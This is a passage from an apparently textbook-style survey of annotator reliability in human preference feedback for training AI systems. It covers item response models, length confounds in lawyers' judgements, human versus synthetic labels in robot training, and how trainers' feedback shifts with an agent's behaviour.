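| Facts the annotator can't check | Number of factual claims, and whether the person opened a source | People may open sources only when they already suspect an error |
| Several good answers | Separate buttons for "both good" and "can't tell" | Some people avoid both buttons |

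More careful annotators would remove only some of the inconsistency in human feedback, because people's preferences also differ. For example, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose (from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Hard items and careless annotators

Items that several people answer help to distinguish a hard item from a careless annotator. In this invented example, the researcher has sorted 20 calibration items by how often other people got them right:

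| | Ten easy items | Ten hard items | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical annotator | 9.5 | 6 | 15.5 |
| Dana | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Emil | 7 | 7 | 14 |

Dana's errors are all on items that many people get wrong, and a typical annotator would do at least as badly on the hard items about 17% of the time. Emil missed three easy items, which would happen to a typical annotator only about 1% of the time, so he is probably careless.

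Item response theory, a branch of psychological testing, turns this reasoning into a formula. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This model is the earlier regression for personal factors, with only the person and item terms. Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty labels it correctly half the time. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), methods such as GLAD (2009) estimate ability and difficulty together from the labels alone.

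*am-ELO* (2025) instead multiplies the gap between the options by the annotator's ability, which plays the same role as β in the Bradley-Terry model. With a positive β, accuracy never drops below 50%, however small the gap, whereas in the Rasch model it can fall towards zero. This makes the Rasch model more realistic for misleading items, such as a fluent answer that hides an error most people miss.

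With only five answers per item, an item that people get right 60% of the time will look easy in about a third of cases, because at least four of the five answers will be right. The estimates also go wrong if people choose which items to answer. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who had labelled only a minority of the items, so that person's habits could not be separated from the effect of which items they had labelled. The paper also distinguishes a missing answer from an "unclear" one, which means that the annotator could not judge the item.

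Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no split between a good group and a bad one. The annotator removed as the worst therefore often differs from the rest only in degree, since someone in any group has to agree least. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of six annotators, who agreed with the others 49% of the time, while the others agreed among themselves 56% of the time.

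### Evidence on difficulty and length

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026), five experts ranked research reports written by six AI systems. Two experts ranked each set of three reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes. They agreed on 73.1% of the comparisons between the best and worst systems, but on only 55.3% of those between the top two. This is consistent with small differences being harder to judge. But if the systems appeared equally often, each percentage comes from only about 40 pairs, and chance could explain the gap (z is about 1.7).

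Much of the disagreement involved ties. Across all six systems, agreement was 55.0% when one expert's tie and another's choice counted as disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule. Hwang and colleagues call the lenient rule half credit, but half credit could have raised agreement to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. The experts also had different ideas of a good report. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

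Length is difficult to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good and intermediate work on each of 30 legal tasks. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 lawyers preferred the output meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

The researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to find out how much length mattered. They kept each excellent output and regenerated the weaker one, which had been shorter, to make it longer than the excellent one by about the same number of words.

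| Pair | Comparisons | Chose the excellent output originally | Chose it when it was the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers originally did better when the gap in quality was larger (74.4% against 64.2%), though the difference would not quite be significant even if all the answers were independent. The effect of length is much clearer. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 percentage points, half of the overall drop. The excellent output then has an advantage of only 7.0 points over an even split (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 13.2).

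Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, because a longer legal analysis may contain more useful material. The lawyers also didn't simply pick the longer output. If they had, they would have matched the intended order almost every time in the original study. The size of the length difference had little effect in that study. The intended order may also be an imperfect standard. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched it in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years, perhaps just because the senior lawyers prefer shorter documents.

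Many of the lawyers probably skimmed. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, yet in half the pairs the difference in length alone was about 600 words or more. (Each lawyer saw the same three outputs in three different pairings, so they didn't have to read everything afresh each time.)

Skimming may not increase disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read chatbot answers before choosing, found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing with others. Annotators who reread passages tended to agree more, while long or looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. But two people who skim can easily agree because they both missed the same factual error.

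Findeis, Weers and colleagues tested this kind of error in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They generated pairs of long factual answers and inserted mistakes into one of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called a tie 18% of the time and picked the right answer in 76.8% of the other cases, which is 72% accuracy overall if ties count as half correct. An AI judge's accuracy rose from 63% to 81% when it could check claims through web searches, but a more detailed prompt alone raised it to 78%.

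None of these experiments varied total length alone. A researcher could insert the same false sentence into a 100-word and a 1,000-word version of an answer, then randomly assign each annotator one version. Giving a random half of the annotators a search button would show how much of the difficulty comes from being unable to check claims.

### Human and synthetic labels during training

Whether judgements become harder as training goes on may depend on the task. People often expect them to, and this seems reasonable for a chatbot that starts with a mixture of good and useless answers and ends up writing mostly good ones, because the later answers are closer in quality. A simulated robot starts by flailing about, so its early clips may also be hard to compare because they are all bad.

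*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) collected human feedback throughout the training of a simulated two-legged robot, which had to learn to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority's choice became the label. The reward model trained on 100 of these pairs per round. In total, 2,033 crowdworkers from 46 countries took part. For comparison, other robots learned from synthetic labels, which came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

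The scores below are fractions of the reward earned by a robot that trained directly on the true reward. The human result comes first.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after one round of feedback | 0.66 and 0.54 | 0.87 and 0.69 | 1.01 and 0.96 |
| Full training, while feedback continued | 0.59 and 0.60 | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.40 and 0.42 |
| Full training, after feedback ended | 0.61 and 0.96 | 0.80 and 0.91 | 0.53 and 0.60 |

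Metcalf and colleagues conclude that human feedback works better than synthetic feedback early in training but worse late in training. The early advantage appears only in a separate test, where both kinds of label were given to the same clips. In full training, the two kinds of feedback performed equally well until the last round.

The late advantage of synthetic labels doesn't show that people's late judgements were worse, either. It appeared after feedback had stopped, when the robots were using reward models trained on all ten rounds. A more direct test would train one robot on human labels in the first five rounds and synthetic labels in the last five, and another in the reverse order.

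Agreement between people rose during training, with Fleiss' kappa at about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. The paper suggests in one place that judging became harder as the robot improved and in another that it became easier. The rise in kappa supports the second suggestion. People often called ties early in training, whereas the synthetic labels never included ties. Metcalf and colleagues think this is why human labels were more useful at first. That is plausible, because a program that never calls ties records a firm preference even when the difference between two flailing robots is trivial. Letting the program call ties would test this explanation.

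In the first round, the majority's choice matched the synthetic label for 71% of pairs in the standing task, 75% in walking and 58% in running. Over all of training, standing had the lowest match, although people agreed strongly with one another about it in the later rounds. They may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the reward formula. Standing was also the task where robots trained on human labels scored furthest below those trained on synthetic labels. The reward formula both produced the synthetic labels and graded the finished robots, which gave the synthetic labels an advantage.

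The researchers also trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement. Training on a random 100 gave better results for standing and walking, and slightly worse results for running. Training on the 100 with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with summaries gave a similar result.

If each person is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer from 50 people is right about 90% of the time. The study therefore shows how well a robot learns from a crowd's combined judgement. Most projects can't afford 50 answers per pair, and training on a single annotator's labels could work much less well at any stage.

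### Separating the stage of training from time in the session

To separate the agent's progress from the annotator's growing practice and tiredness, a researcher can store outputs and shuffle them:

1. Save early, middle and late checkpoints from several training runs, so that the quirks of one run don't look like an effect of the stage.
2. Draw pairs at random from each checkpoint, with both outputs in a pair from the same one. Metcalf and colleagues chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, a rule that can change the difficulty of the items as the reward model learns.
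3. Give each annotator a random order in which every part of the session contains items from all stages. RLHF-Blender's progressive sampling would defeat the purpose here.
4. Spread calibration items of constant difficulty through the whole session. If accuracy on these changes, the annotator has changed.

Suppose this produces the following accuracy (the numbers are invented):

| | First hour | Third hour |
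|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 85% | 80% |
| Late checkpoint | 75% | 70% |

In ordinary training, the researcher would have data only for the early checkpoint in the first hour and the late one in the third. Accuracy would fall from 85% to 70%, and the researcher could not explain why. The full table shows that 10 points of the drop come from the stage of training and 5 from time in the session. In a real study, the regression from the section on personal factors can estimate both effects if it includes the checkpoint as a predictor.

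Adding the gap in known reward between the options to the regression shows whether late items are harder only because that gap is smaller. If so, the effect of the checkpoint should largely disappear. When there is no known reward, longer decision times on late items would suggest that the options are closer in quality.

Shuffling the outputs means that annotators see skilled behaviour from the beginning. Someone who has just watched a clean backflip may judge a clumsy attempt from early in training more harshly than someone who has seen only early attempts. To measure this effect, researchers can show a second group the outputs in training order and compare how the two groups judge early-training outputs in the first few minutes of annotation, when only the shuffled group has also seen outputs from late in training.

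### People teaching an agent that learns from them

Stored outputs can't respond to the annotator. Someone training a live agent sees whether it improves, and may change their feedback as a result.

In *How Humans Teach Agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students trained an agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The students' beliefs made little difference to how often they gave feedback or how well the agent learned. The researchers had mostly expected students who thought the agent was learning to give much less feedback once it was playing reasonably well.

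In a second experiment, one version of the agent made more moves that it had learned to rate as poor whenever the trainer gave feedback less often. People gave this agent more feedback overall, but Knox and colleagues could not tell whether it played better as a result. How much feedback a trainer gives can therefore depend on how the agent reacts to that trainer, and a shuffled set of recordings cannot reproduce this effect.

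People can also rate the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved earlier. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain areas. The dog's behaviour was scripted to be bad, mediocre or good for two rounds, then mediocre in the same way for every participant in the third. People rated the dog's first step in the third round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if mediocre and −10.8 if good.

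Praise for the same step therefore depended on whether it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest this could also explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, although fatigue is another possibility. Comparisons are probably less vulnerable to this effect than ratings because people see both options on the screen, but this experiment did not include comparisons.

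A researcher can measure how a responsive agent affects feedback by pairing people so that one trains a live agent and the other gives feedback on a recording of the same behaviour in the same order. Since both see identical behaviour, any systematic difference in their feedback comes from the agent's response to the first person or from that person's knowledge that the agent is learning. The Tetris experiment suggests that this knowledge matters little, but the students who thought they were watching a recording were also training a live agent.
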